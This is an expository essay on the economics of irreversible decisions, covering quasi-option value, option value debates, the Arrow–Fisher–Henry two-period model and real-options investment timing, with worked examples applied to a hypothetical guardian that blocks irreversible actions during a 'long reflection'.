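# Irreversible choices, quasi-option value and real options: how cautious a guardian of reflection should be

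## Why an irreversible choice differs from an ordinary one

An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at a cost nobody would pay. Economists' usual examples are clearing an old forest and building a plant that can make only one product. Someone who expects to know more next year can correct a reversible decision then, but not an irreversible one. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this difference has a value that a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Later work on business investment, known as real options, turned the idea into rules about when to act.

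Much the same reasoning appears in a proposal from moral philosophy that humanity should put off its largest irreversible choices until it has thought much harder about what is valuable. How far the economics supports that proposal, and how cautious an authority protecting it should be, depend on a few basic ideas about weighing costs and benefits over time.

### Expected value, discounting and net present value

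The expected value of an uncertain payment is the sum of the possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of $150 or $50 has an expected value of $100. A risk-neutral person cares only about this figure, while a risk-averse person would accept a certain payment of somewhat less than $100 instead of the gamble.

Discounting makes payments at different dates comparable by converting them to their value today. If money earns 10 percent a year, $100 today grows to $110 in a year, so $110 next year is worth $100 now. Each further year of delay divides a payment's present value by another 1.1.

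The net present value (NPV) of acting now, compared with never acting, is the expected benefits, discounted to today, minus the costs. Business schools teach students to invest if the NPV is zero or more.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives a small example where the rule fails. A firm can spend $800, which it can never recover, to build a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

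Suppose the firm builds now. The expected price is $100 in every year, and $100 a year forever, starting today, is worth $1,100. Subtracting the $800 cost gives an NPV of $300, so under the rule the firm should build.

Now suppose the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up. At $150 a widget, the factory will be worth $1,650, which is $850 more than it costs. At $50 a widget, it would be worth only $550, so the firm wouldn't build. The price has a one-half chance of rising, so the expected profit from waiting is $425, or $386 after discounting by one year. That is $86 more than the expected profit from building now, even though that option's NPV is comfortably positive.

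The NPV rule compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out the plan of acting later if the news is good. Pindyck describes this omission as a missing cost. Building the factory "kills" an option worth $386, so its full cost is $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 it will bring in. If the firm had to build today or not at all, it would have no option to lose, and the NPV rule would be correct. A firm can be in that position when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or when a patent is about to expire.

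Pindyck does not break the $86 down, but his numbers allow it. If the firm waits a year and then builds regardless of the price, the plan is worth $273. This is $27 less than building at once, because the firm gives up a $100 sale and saves only $73 in interest on the $800. The $27 is the cost of delay, which is the benefit lost by holding an action back until more is known. But waiting also lets the firm choose not to build if the price falls. This spares it a $250 loss with probability one half, which is worth $114 today. The $114 is the quasi-option value, the expected gain from being able to use later information once the firm has postponed the irreversible action. Subtracting the cost of delay from the quasi-option value gives the $86, apart from rounding.

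Waiting is not always better. Pindyck finds that the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642. With a cheap factory, the firm would lose little if the price fell, but by waiting it would still give up the same first-year sale.

### The three ingredients

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, attributes the value of waiting to uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn by waiting. They are easy to remove one at a time in the factory example. Only the first row below is Pindyck's own comparison; the others apply the same arithmetic to his figures.

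| Case | Build now | Wait a year | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients present | $300 | $386 | Wait |
| No uncertainty: the price stays at $100 | $300 | $273 | Build now |
| No irreversibility: the firm can sell the factory for $800 next year | $414 | $386 | Build now |
| No later information: the price moves, but the firm must decide without seeing it | $300 | $273 | Build now |

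Without uncertainty, the firm has nothing to find out, and delay costs it $27. Delay also costs $27 when the risk is as great as before but no information will arrive later, a case people often overlook. Ignorance alone is no reason to wait because, as the OECD says, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

When resale is possible, the firm still learns the price next year, and the news is just as useful, but the firm doesn't have to delay building to use it. It can build now, make its first sale, and get its $800 back if the price falls. Building now and reselling if the price falls beats waiting by exactly the cost of delay.

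Economists weigh the three ingredients differently. The OECD notes a view that uncertainty and learning matter most and irreversibility matters little, though most writers still treat irreversibility as essential.

Irreversibility also comes in degrees. A steel plant can only make steel, so buyers will pay little for the plant when demand for steel collapses. Office equipment and trucks are useful to any firm, but Pindyck counts even these as partly irreversible purchases because they resell for well below their price when new. Reiling and Anderson (1980), in *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, treat irreversibility as a matter of time and money. A lost redwood forest could return after enough centuries if seeds remained, but not if the last seed were lost, yet for practical purposes people call both losses irreversible.

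*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) gives a more formal definition. A position is irreversible if the system moves to the same next state whatever the decision-maker does. The world may still change, but the decision-maker has no influence over how. Short of that extreme, one position is more flexible than another if the decision-maker can reach more new positions from it at any given cost.

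A person who cannot change course cannot use new information, however good it is. So the better the information a decision-maker expects, the more there is to gain by staying flexible. Graham-Tomasi applies this to tropical forests, where the prospect of better research into their value should lead to more conservation today, even though the research might find the forests less valuable than people now believe. He calls this the basic idea, but it can fail, and he spends most of his effort on the conditions under which it holds.

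### An older "option value"

"Option value" already had another meaning in economics before 1974, and the two are easy to confuse. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that society may benefit from subsidizing some goods that private firms cannot supply at a profit. His main example, as Reiling and Anderson retell it, is a privately owned park with a unique feature, such as giant sequoias. The owner charges each visitor the most that visitor would pay, still cannot cover the costs, and decides to close. Weisbrod objected that other people would pay something to keep the option of visiting, but many of them will never come, and the owner cannot charge them. He thought this demand was significant where people buy rarely and unpredictably, and where restarting a service is very expensive.

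Economists then disputed whether this payment is anything more than the benefit people can expect from their future visits. They measure that benefit by consumer's surplus, the gap between the most a person would pay and the price. Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman (1971) defined option value as the highest price a person would pay for the option, minus the expected consumer's surplus. In their model, option value is a kind of insurance premium, which is positive for a risk-averse person, zero for a risk-neutral one and negative for a risk-seeking one.

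Richard Schmalensee (1972), with support from Peter Bohm (1975), showed that the premium can be negative even for risk-averse people, because preservation has risks of its own and the sign depends on whether preserving or developing is riskier. Arrow and Robert Lind had argued in 1970 that the cost of bearing a risk shrinks almost to nothing when a large population shares it, which leaves a government little reason to be risk-averse on society's behalf. Schmalensee replied that the benefits of public projects often go to a small part of society. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, found a flaw in the park example. If the owner can charge every visitor the most they would pay, an option to visit is worth nothing, because the visit will leave its holder no better off. Reiling and Anderson saw no reliable way to find the sign or size of option value, and advised against adjusting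 cost-benefit studies for it.

None of this affects quasi-option value. Graham-Tomasi stresses that Arrow and Fisher derived it for a risk-neutral decision-maker, and Pindyck's widget factory example supports the point. Even if the firm removes all of its price risk by selling widgets in advance on a futures market, building now is still worth $300 and waiting is still better. The firm waits because it may avoid a bad purchase, whatever its attitude to risk.

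Freeman and his co-authors, whom the OECD quotes with approval, call quasi-option value a benefit of better decision-making procedures. It is not a separate benefit to add to the accounts alongside timber or tourism, because a proper comparison of building now with waiting and then choosing already includes it. An analyst who makes that comparison and then gives preservation a bonus for "keeping options open" counts the same gain twice.

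### The long reflection and its guardian

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed applying this kind of patience to civilization as a whole, through a "long reflection", a long period in which humanity avoids irreversible choices while it works out what is of value. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements of the idea. He points out that Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery, and infers that people today are probably making mistakes of similar size. He concludes that they should put great weight on "moral option value" and on gaining moral information. In his view, humanity should first bring the risk of extinction close to zero, and then keep as many options open as it can while it studies what is of value.

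Estimates of how long the long reflection would take vary enormously. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* cites "centuries (or more)" from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from a research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. In another interview, MacAskill spoke of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years and called the delay trivial for a civilization that might last billions of years. His more recent essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* presents the long reflection as one proposal within a broader idea, "viatopia", a state of society from which humanity could steer towards a very good future without yet knowing what it looks like.

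The proposal has all three ingredients, at least in theory. People are uncertain about what is valuable. Some choices look permanent, and the Global Priorities Institute gives the example of attempting to spread to the stars. Moral inquiry is supposed to provide the later information. Critics doubt parts of this, partly because making humanity safe enough to reflect may itself require irreversible decisions.

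MacAskill left open how to organize such a period, including what would happen to people who preferred not to wait. One way to make the problem precise is to imagine a guardian, an authority that protects a long reflection and whose only power is to block irreversible actions. The guardian does not decide what is valuable or direct anyone's research.

A guardian would usually have to rule on an action before anyone knows whether it can be undone, whereas Pindyck's firm knows from the start that it cannot recover its $800. Even for something as familiar as clearing a forest, the answer can be unclear. The OECD points out that a second forest may grow back and look much like the old one but have a different ecology, and whether that counts as undoing the loss depends on what turns out to matter. Wrongly permitting an action would deprive later generations of a choice they would have wanted,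 while blocking a reversible one would make them wait for no benefit, as in the resale case above.

Economists wrote about irreversibility for firms considering factories and public agencies considering dams and forests, so applying their results to a guardian of reflection is an inference. The basic comparison between acting now and waiting to choose with better information seems general enough to carry over. Other parts of the theory fit less well. The firm risks its own money, whereas the guardian would restrain other people. The firm also learns the widget price after a year, while moral questions may never be settled that way. Discounting is perhaps the most awkward part. At the factory's 10 percent rate, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $73 today, so the results of a 10,000-year inquiry would count for practically nothing. Anyone who applies the argument to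 the long reflection has to defend a very different rate or some other way of weighing the distant future.

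## The two-period model of Arrow, Fisher and Henry

The economists who first put a value on waiting were thinking about governments and land, while Pindyck's widget factory comes from later work on business investment. In *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked how a government should treat an activity such as developing wild land when the damage is uncertain. They found that this uncertainty can reduce the net benefit of an irreversible activity, and that a good policy will usually restrict such an activity to some degree.

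Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, started with planners who had to decide whether to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. They could spare the trees and still build the road later, but nobody could restore the old forest once it was felled.

Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, called the advantage of waiting an option value, while Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value. Their term avoids confusion with the older "option value" of Weisbrod and his critics. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, credits these 1974 papers with opening up the study of decisions that society may do better to postpone until it knows more.

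### Choose, learn, choose again

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the 1974 model in an easier form. A decision-maker has a tract of wild land and considers two periods, the present and the future.

1. In the present, she either develops the tract or preserves it. She knows what each choice will yield in this period.
2. Time passes, and she may or may not find out what development and preservation will be worth in the future.
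3. In the future, if she preserved the tract, she chooses again. If she developed it, she has no second choice, because development is irreversible.

Fisher and Hanemann simplify the problem by assuming that benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing. (If benefits are nonlinear and she can develop part of the tract, the results need extra conditions.) They also assume that what she learns doesn't depend on whether she develops. They defend this with the example of a wild species that may have medicinal value, which people discover by studying the species and not by clearing its habitat. The argument changes if she can learn only by developing.

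Finally, the decision-maker maximizes expected benefits, which can be in money or in units of utility that already allow for a dislike of risk.

### A worked example

The model fits a guardian deciding whether to permit or block an action. Suppose that the action is irreversible and that permitting it yields 20 at once. Later, it will prove either good (probability 0.7), which would be worth another 60, or bad (probability 0.3), which would be worth −100.

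Blocking yields nothing for now, but the guardian can lift the block later. If it does, the world gets the 60 or the −100, but not the 20. The figures are present values, and the unit doesn't matter.

The later outcome is worth 12 on average (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100). Permitting now is therefore worth 20 + 12 = 32. Never permitting is worth zero, so the NPV of permitting now is also 32, and a guardian following the NPV rule would permit.

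Now suppose the guardian blocks the action, finds out whether it is good or bad, and then decides again. If the action is good, the guardian permits it and the world gains 60. If it is bad, the guardian keeps the block in place and nothing happens. Blocking is therefore worth 0.7 × 60 = 42, which is 10 more than permitting now.

If the guardian blocks and learns nothing, it will face the same gamble later. The gamble is worth 12 on average, so the guardian will take it and end up with that 12, having given up 20 for no reason.

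The table shows the arithmetic next to Fisher and Hanemann's general formulas, written in slightly simpler notation. B₁ and B₂ are present and future benefits, followed by (1) if the action goes ahead and (0) if it does not. E means the expected value, and max means the larger of two amounts.

| Plan | General formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)] | 20 + 12 = 32 |
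| Block, then decide without learning | B₁(0) + max(E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]) | 0 + max(0, 12) = 12 |
| Block, then decide with learning | B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0), B₂(1))] | 0 + 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 0 = 42 |

Quasi-option value is the value of preserving with learning minus the value of preserving without it. Here it is the bottom row minus the middle row, 42 − 12 = 30. In this example it also equals the avoidable loss, which is the expected harm that later information would let the guardian avoid (a 0.3 chance of losing 100).

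Delay gives up the 20 that the world would have had at once. Since 30 is more than 20, the guardian should block the action. Arrow and Fisher's description of a reduction in net benefits gives the same answer. If the guardian subtracts the 30 from the action's immediate yield of 20, permitting now is 10 worse than waiting.

### Why quasi-option value is never negative

A decision-maker who learns before choosing can't expect to do worse than one who doesn't, because she can always ignore the news and do what she would have done anyway. In the formulas, the one who learns picks the larger benefit in each possible future before the average is taken, while the other has to average first and then pick one course for every future. Fisher and Hanemann use Jensen's inequality to show that picking before averaging is always at least as good as averaging before picking.

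Quasi-option value is zero when no possible news would change the later decision. If the bad outcome were worth +10 instead of −100, the guardian would still not know whether to expect 60 or 10, but it would permit the action later in either case. Delay would then lose 20 without improving the decision.

The proof depends on the later decision-maker wanting the same things as the present one and using new information sensibly. It also assumes that this information is free.

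Fisher and Hanemann assume that the news removes all uncertainty. Less reliable news is worth less, as the running example shows. Suppose a study will report whether the action is good or bad, with an 80 percent chance of being right in either case. The guardian blocks the action, waits for the study, and permits the action only if the report is favorable. It will correctly permit a good action with probability 0.56, which adds 33.6 to the expected value, and wrongly permit a bad one with probability 0.06, which subtracts 6. Waiting is then worth 27.6, less than the 32 from permitting now. Quasi-option value has dropped from 30 to 15.6 and no longer makes up for the loss from delay.

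In this example, blocking is the better choice only if the study would be right more than about 86 percent of the time. That is a demanding standard for moral inquiry, where people still disagree about which old arguments succeeded. The required accuracy would be lower if the loss from delay were smaller or if the bad outcome were worse.

### Comparing quasi-option value with net present value

An NPV larger than quasi-option value is not enough to justify permitting an action. In the running example, the NPV is 32 and quasi-option value is 30, yet blocking is better.

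Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the error arises because the two figures have different baselines. NPV measures the value of acting now relative to never acting, while quasi-option value measures the value of postponing with learning relative to postponing without it. Someone who postpones without learning can still act later, and that possibility may also have value, which Traeger calls the simple option value. In the example it is 12, the average value of permitting the action later without new information.

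His rule is to act now only if NPV is greater than the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Here the sum is 42 and NPV is 32, so the guardian should wait. An NPV below quasi-option value is enough to justify waiting, but if NPV is above it, the analyst also needs the simple option value to decide.

Traeger's illustration contains the same trap. A project costs 1 today and will return either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Its NPV is 1. If a unit of benefit next period is worth 0.9 today, quasi-option value is only 0.45, which is less than the NPV, but simple option value is 0.9. Together they come to 1.35, which is more than the NPV, so waiting is better. If a unit next period is worth less than two-thirds of a unit today, the decision-maker should go ahead now, because she is too impatient for the information to be worth the delay.

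Fisher and Hanemann have a shortcut for cases like the running example, where the action looks worthwhile on average in the later period. The decision-maker can compare only her present gain from acting, which is 20 here, with the quasi-option value, which is 30. Traeger also shows how to reach the same decisions from the Dixit–Pindyck option value, which is the net gain from being able to act now or later, with learning, rather than now or never. That value is 10 in the example.

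### Henry's theorem about averages

Planners often deal with uncertainty by replacing each unknown with a single best estimate. For the Paris ring road, that would mean treating the forest's expected future value as certain. Henry proved that someone who replaces random quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she is indifferent to risk.

Fisher and Hanemann's short proof covers all-or-nothing choices. Replacing the action's uncertain later worth with its average does not change the expected result of acting now, because the decision-maker has no later choice to make. In the running example, that result is 32 whether or not she learns anything. But averaging undervalues waiting, because it leaves out the good decisions she could make after hearing the news. Someone who treats the action's later worth as a certain 12 will value blocking at 12, when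 it is worth 42.

So a planner who works with averages will sometimes act when she should have waited, but never the reverse.

The table shows how large a mistake this can lead her to make as the probability that the action is good changes. It uses the payoffs from the running example.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of permitting now | Value of blocking and learning | Quasi-option value | Choice based on averages | Best choice |
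|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −16 | 24 | 24 | Block | Block |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Either | Block |
| 0.625 | 20 | 37.5 | 37.5 | Permit | Block |
| 0.7 | 32 | 42 | 30 | Permit | Block |
| 0.8 | 48 | 48 | 20 | Permit | Either |
| 0.9 | 64 | 54 | 10 | Permit | Permit |

A guardian working with averages would permit the action whenever it was more likely than not to be good, but it should require a probability of at least 0.8. If the probability were between 0.5 and 0.8, it would make the error Henry described.

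Quasi-option value is highest at 0.625, where the later gamble has an expected value of zero. News is most useful there because the decision is most evenly balanced. At 0.9 the news would probably confirm what the guardian already believed, so it would not be worth waiting for. A guardian that blocked every action that could turn out badly would be wrong in the bottom row, even though the action could do permanent harm worth 100.

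### Quasi-option value and the value of information

Decision analysts already measured the value of learning something by the expected value of perfect information. This is the gain a decision-maker can expect from finding out the truth before her later choice, if she makes the best first choice both with and without that prospect. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argued that quasi-option value is different, though it looks similar, contrary to some claims in the literature at the time.

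Quasi-option value differs in that it assumes the decision-maker has already preserved the land, so Fisher and Hanemann call it a conditional value of information. Suppose the guardian in the running example has already blocked the action. Without news it will end up with 12, and with news it can expect 42, so it should be willing to pay up to 30 for a study that reveals the truth.

Now suppose the guardian has not decided yet. If it knows that no study is coming, it will permit the action and get 32. If it knows that a study is coming, it will block the action and expect 42, so the prospect of the study is worth only 10 to it.

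Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information. The difference between them depends on what the decision-maker would choose in each case, and changing only the immediate yield in the running example produces every possibility.

| Immediate yield from permitting | Best choice without learning | Best choice with learning | Value of information | Quasi-option value |
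|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Block | Block | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | Permit | Block | 10 | 30 |
| 40 | Permit | Permit | 0 | 30 |

If the immediate yield is −5, the guardian would block with or without the study, so the study is worth the full 30. If the yield is 40, the guardian would permit with or without the study, which is then worth nothing because it comes too late to affect anything. Quasi-option value is still 30, because it measures what the guardian would gain from the study if it had blocked.

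In the table, the prospect of learning never turns a block into a permission, and Fisher and Hanemann prove that it cannot do so in their model. This is the simplest form of the irreversibility effect, in which expecting to know more later can make a decision-maker hold back from an irreversible step but can never make her take one.

Hanemann also wrote about this relationship on his own, in *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989), and Traeger includes his name with those of Arrow, Fisher and Henry when he refers to quasi-option value. The result means that an estimate of what research is worth to an undecided planner gives a minimum for quasi-option value. However, a large quasi-option value is not enough to justify blocking. In the last row, the guardian would give up 40 to gain 30 by blocking.

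The benefit of acting at once varies widely between real cases. Fisher and Krutilla describe the Overthrust Belt in the Rocky Mountains, where new drilling methods had made oil and gas worth looking for under protected land. Existing and proposed wilderness covered only about 5 percent of the belt, and the rest, with other public land, could sustain a prudent search for a very long time, so waiting would have given up little. In the Pacific Northwest, the old trees that sheltered endangered species were also valuable timber, so leaving them alone meant giving up more.

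Fisher and Hanemann suggest that economists could measure quasi-option value by asking an official to suppose she leaves a site undeveloped for now, and to say how much she would pay to learn about its future benefits before deciding again. They warn that this amount may differ from the amount she would accept to go without the information, unless income is a perfect substitute for information in her preferences. They admit that the question is complicated, but they intend it for a sophisticated planner, not a member of the public.

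### Corn in the Sierra de Manantlán

Fisher and Hanemann also work through a numerical example based partly on a real case. In the late 1970s, a search in remote mountains in the Mexican state of Jalisco found a wild relative of corn. It is immune to several major corn viruses and, unlike ordinary corn, grows back every year without replanting. Clearing the area would have destroyed it. Fisher and Krutilla had estimated that a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and soil preparation, though they called the figure highly conjectural.

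Fisher and Hanemann calculate quasi-option value using a simplified model of the American corn market. A cheaper way to grow corn lowers its price and raises output, and they count the combined gain to producers and consumers as the benefit of preservation. They assume a probability of 0.25 that preserving the land will bring any such gain, and a maximum gain of $6.82 billion. They assume a probability of 0.9 that developing it will bring a positive future benefit, and a maximum benefit of $7 billion.

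On these assumptions, developing the land has an expected future benefit of $3.111 billion, and preserving the wild grass only $0.763 billion. But quasi-option value is $328 million, so the decision-maker should develop the land now only if that would bring at least $328 million more in current benefits than preserving it. If she ignored the chance to learn and compared only the averages, she would develop for any current advantage, however small.

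Information can be worth this much even though development is ahead by four to one, because a decision-maker who waits can still preserve the grass if that turns out to be better. Fisher and Hanemann don't break the figure down, but their assumptions imply that about nine-tenths of it comes from the one-in-four chance that the grass proves useful, in which case its benefit would sometimes exceed that of development. The rest comes from cases where the grass is useless but development does more harm than good.

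The probabilities are invented, and Fisher and Hanemann present the case as an illustration. They also admit to "cheating", because they already knew the grass existed. They suggest reading the result as the value in 1976, before anyone had found the grass. An official deciding about a real tract would have to survey its species and then guess how likely any of them were to be useful. A guardian of the long reflection would have even less evidence, because its equivalent of the useful grass might be a moral idea nobody has had yet.

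### Henry's result in the laboratory

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, tested whether student subjects actually respond to the prospect of information as Henry's theory predicts. Henry had sat on the examining board for Rauchs's doctoral thesis on the same subject, *Option value and irreversibility effect* (1995).

Each subject made two choices, which Rauchs and Willinger presented as picking a portfolio now and making an investment later. The portfolios differed in how much freedom they left for the investment. Rauchs and Willinger varied how much information subjects could expect before the second choice, and looked at whether those expecting more picked a more flexible portfolio. They also ran a separate experiment on the subjects' attitudes to risk, and talked with them informally afterwards.

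The subjects did choose more flexibly when they expected more information, and Rauchs and Willinger concluded that the data strongly supported Henry's result. In a French-language paper on the same question, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) added that the effect is compatible with behavior that departs from expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. People may therefore show the effect without doing the calculations in the tables above.

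The experiment is better evidence about the direction of people's responses than about their size, since subjects could lean towards flexibility and still give up far too much or too little of it. *Does timing matter?*, a later study by Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff, examined when farmers chose to invest in an agricultural technology or to abandon it. Neither the classical investment rule nor real-options theory predicted their decisions exactly, although there was some evidence that real-options theory came closer. The farmers also took account of the value of waiting and learned from making the decision repeatedly.

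A civilization cannot practice making its largest irreversible choices. The students and farmers also bore the consequences of their own decisions, whereas a developer who clears a forest leaves most of the loss to other people. Even someone who understands the value of waiting has little reason to wait when others will bear the loss from a mistake, and a guardian would matter most in such cases.

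## Real options and the timing of irreversible investment

In the two-period model, the decision-maker waits once, learns what she needs to know and then makes a final choice. Most investors never reach a point where their uncertainty is resolved. The price of oil, for example, can rise one year and fall the next, and a company that owns an undeveloped field can keep waiting for as long as it likes. The company holds a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a real-world action at a time of its choosing.

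Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel worked out in 1986 when the holder of such an option should stop waiting. A chapter of Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the book that brought real options to a broad audience, centers on their problem. The idea shares some of its origins with quasi-option value. Oprea, Friedman and Anderson note in *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options* (2007) that McDonald and Siegel traced the problem back to Henry and saw their own contribution as allowing for investors who dislike risk.

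### When to stop waiting

In the model, as Pindyck sets it out, a firm can pay a sunk cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The value of the project moves at random:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the average growth rate of V, and σ is its volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. The last term, dz, is a random shock that averages zero and is independent of earlier shocks. The firm knows what the project is worth today but not what it will be worth later, and the range of possible values widens the further ahead it looks.

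The cost of delay depends on the project's payout rate, δ. Suppose investors require a yearly return of μ on a project this risky, but its value grows by only α a year on average. The owner must receive the rest of the return, δ = μ − α, in some other form, such as the rent from an apartment building. A firm that holds only the option to buy the building benefits from the growth but doesn't receive the rent.

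If δ is zero, the firm loses nothing by waiting and should never invest, however profitable the project looks. If δ is very large, the option is worth almost nothing, and the firm is back to the ordinary NPV rule. Between these extremes it should invest as soon as V reaches a trigger, V*:

V* = I · β/(β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}

The risk-free interest rate is r. If δ is positive, β is greater than 1, so the trigger is higher than the cost.

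β can be understood through a promise to pay $1 on the day V first reaches some higher level T. That promise is worth (V/T)ᵝ today, so the higher β is, the faster the promise loses value as T rises.

This gives a simple way to find the best trigger. Suppose the project costs $100 and is worth $100 now, and that β is 2. The firm can choose any trigger, and the table shows what each choice is worth.

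| Trigger | Profit when the firm invests | Value today of $1 at that point | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | $1.00 | $0 |
| $150 | $50 | $0.44 | $22.20 |
| $200 | $100 | $0.25 | $25.00 |
| $300 | $200 | $0.11 | $22.20 |
| $400 | $300 | $0.06 | $18.75 |

Raising the trigger by 1 percent increases the profit by about T/(T − I) percent and reduces the value of the promise by about β percent. At the best trigger these percentages are equal, and solving for T gives the formula for V*. Pindyck gets the same formula by solving a differential equation with three conditions: the option is worthless if V falls to zero, it is worth V* − I at the trigger, and its value curve joins the line for the profit from investing, V − I, without a kink at that point.

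The table also shows that a moderate error in choosing the trigger costs little. A firm that invests at $150, or waits for $300, does only 11 percent worse than one that picks the best trigger. A firm that invests at the break-even point, as the NPV rule allows, loses the whole $25.

### What moves the trigger

Pindyck's baseline sets the interest rate and the payout rate at 4 percent each. He uses volatility of 20 or 30 percent, which he considers conservative for many projects. The multiples below follow from the formula.

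| Interest rate | Payout rate | Volatility | β | Trigger as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 1% | 20% | 1.19 | 6.4 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.8 |

In the second row, the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. If the project costs $100 and is worth $150, investing now would bring a profit of $50, but the option to invest later is worth $56.25.

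Doubling the volatility to 40 percent raises the multiple to 3.7. The firm can take advantage of large increases in V and ignore large falls, so bigger swings make the option more valuable. Higher volatility can also raise a company's value while reducing its investment, and Pindyck thinks this helps to explain how oil companies behaved in the mid-1980s. Oil prices had fallen, and people had become less sure about future prices. The companies cut their spending on development but paid more than ever for offshore leases.

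A higher payout rate has the opposite effect. At 8 percent, the firm misses twice as much income by waiting, and the multiple falls to 1.4. At 1 percent, the multiple is 6.4.

Higher interest rates also discourage investment, because they make postponing it more attractive. With the payout rate fixed, a higher interest rate reduces the present value of a cost the firm will pay later but leaves the present value of what it will receive unchanged. The usual textbook explanation is instead that higher rates reduce the value of future returns.

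### Why good news doesn't matter

Volatility makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980, published in a journal in 1983) that only the bad ones are a reason to wait. In his model, an investor can commit to a project now or wait another period while the cost of building it rises. She should commit only if the cost of waiting is greater than the probability that next period's news will make her regret committing, multiplied by the average size of that regret. Bernanke measures regret by what she would then pay to have her option back.

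In Pindyck's widget factory example, waiting a year was $86 better than building at once when the price could rise to $150 or fall to $50. If it could rise to $1,500 instead, building now would have an NPV of $7,050, almost nine times the factory's $800 cost, but waiting would still be $86 better. The larger rise doesn't change the advantage of waiting because the firm will own the factory on either plan if the price rises. The plans differ only in the first year's sale, the interest on the $800, and what happens if the price falls.

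Bernanke proves a general version. If an investor is indifferent between committing and waiting, and the outcomes she would regret become more likely or more severe, she will wait. This holds whether she enjoys risk or avoids it, and even if the good outcomes improve so much that the project looks better on average.

This would greatly simplify a guardian's task. It would not have to estimate how good an action might turn out to be, on which enthusiasts and skeptics are likely to disagree most, and could concentrate on the chance and size of the regret and on the loss from delay. But the result holds only if the loss from delay does not depend on how good the outcome might be. The factory meets this condition because its first sale brings in $100 whatever the price does afterward. A possible cure for a disease does not, because the better the cure, the more patients a year's delay harms.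 A guardian could not work out the loss from delay without asking how good the cure might be.

As in the factory example, uncertainty is a reason to wait only if more information is coming. Bernanke used this to explain why investment rises and falls so sharply over the business cycle. In one of his examples, an economy that imports energy can build either energy-intensive or energy-saving machines. Exporters unexpectedly form a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investment can collapse because investors want to find out which kind of machine to build, even though building machines seems better than leaving resources idle.

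He also describes an investor who learns from repeated results, and compares her beliefs to an urn of black and white marbles. She adds a white marble for each favorable result and a black one for each unfavorable one, and the share of white marbles is her estimate of the chance of success. Each new marble changes her estimate less as the urn fills, so she becomes more willing to invest even if her estimate stays the same.

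A guardian could apply the same test to moral inquiry. People might go on disagreeing for centuries, but if new arguments had stopped changing anyone's mind, the disagreement would no longer be a good reason to block an irreversible choice.

### Two option values and a dispute

After Dixit and Pindyck's book came out, environmental economists asked whether its option value was the same as quasi-option value. The two differ in the running example of a guardian, where quasi-option value is 30 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 42 − 32 = 10. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the gain from being free to act now or later instead of now or never.

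Traeger relates quasi-option value to the Dixit–Pindyck value using the simple option value, which is 12 here. If waiting is the better plan and NPV is positive, the Dixit–Pindyck value is quasi-option value plus simple option value minus NPV, or 30 + 12 − 32 = 10. If NPV is negative, there is nothing to subtract, because someone facing a now-or-never choice would refuse. If waiting is the worse plan, the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, because nobody is obliged to wait.

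Changing the action's immediate yield, and nothing else, shows how the two values come apart.

| Immediate yield | NPV | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −8 | 30 | 12 | 42 | Block |
| 0 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 30 | Block |
| 20 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 10 | Block |
| 40 | 52 | 30 | 12 | 0 | Permit |

Quasi-option value is the same in every row, but the Dixit–Pindyck value also depends on the cost of the block. The two are equal in the second row, where delay costs nothing.

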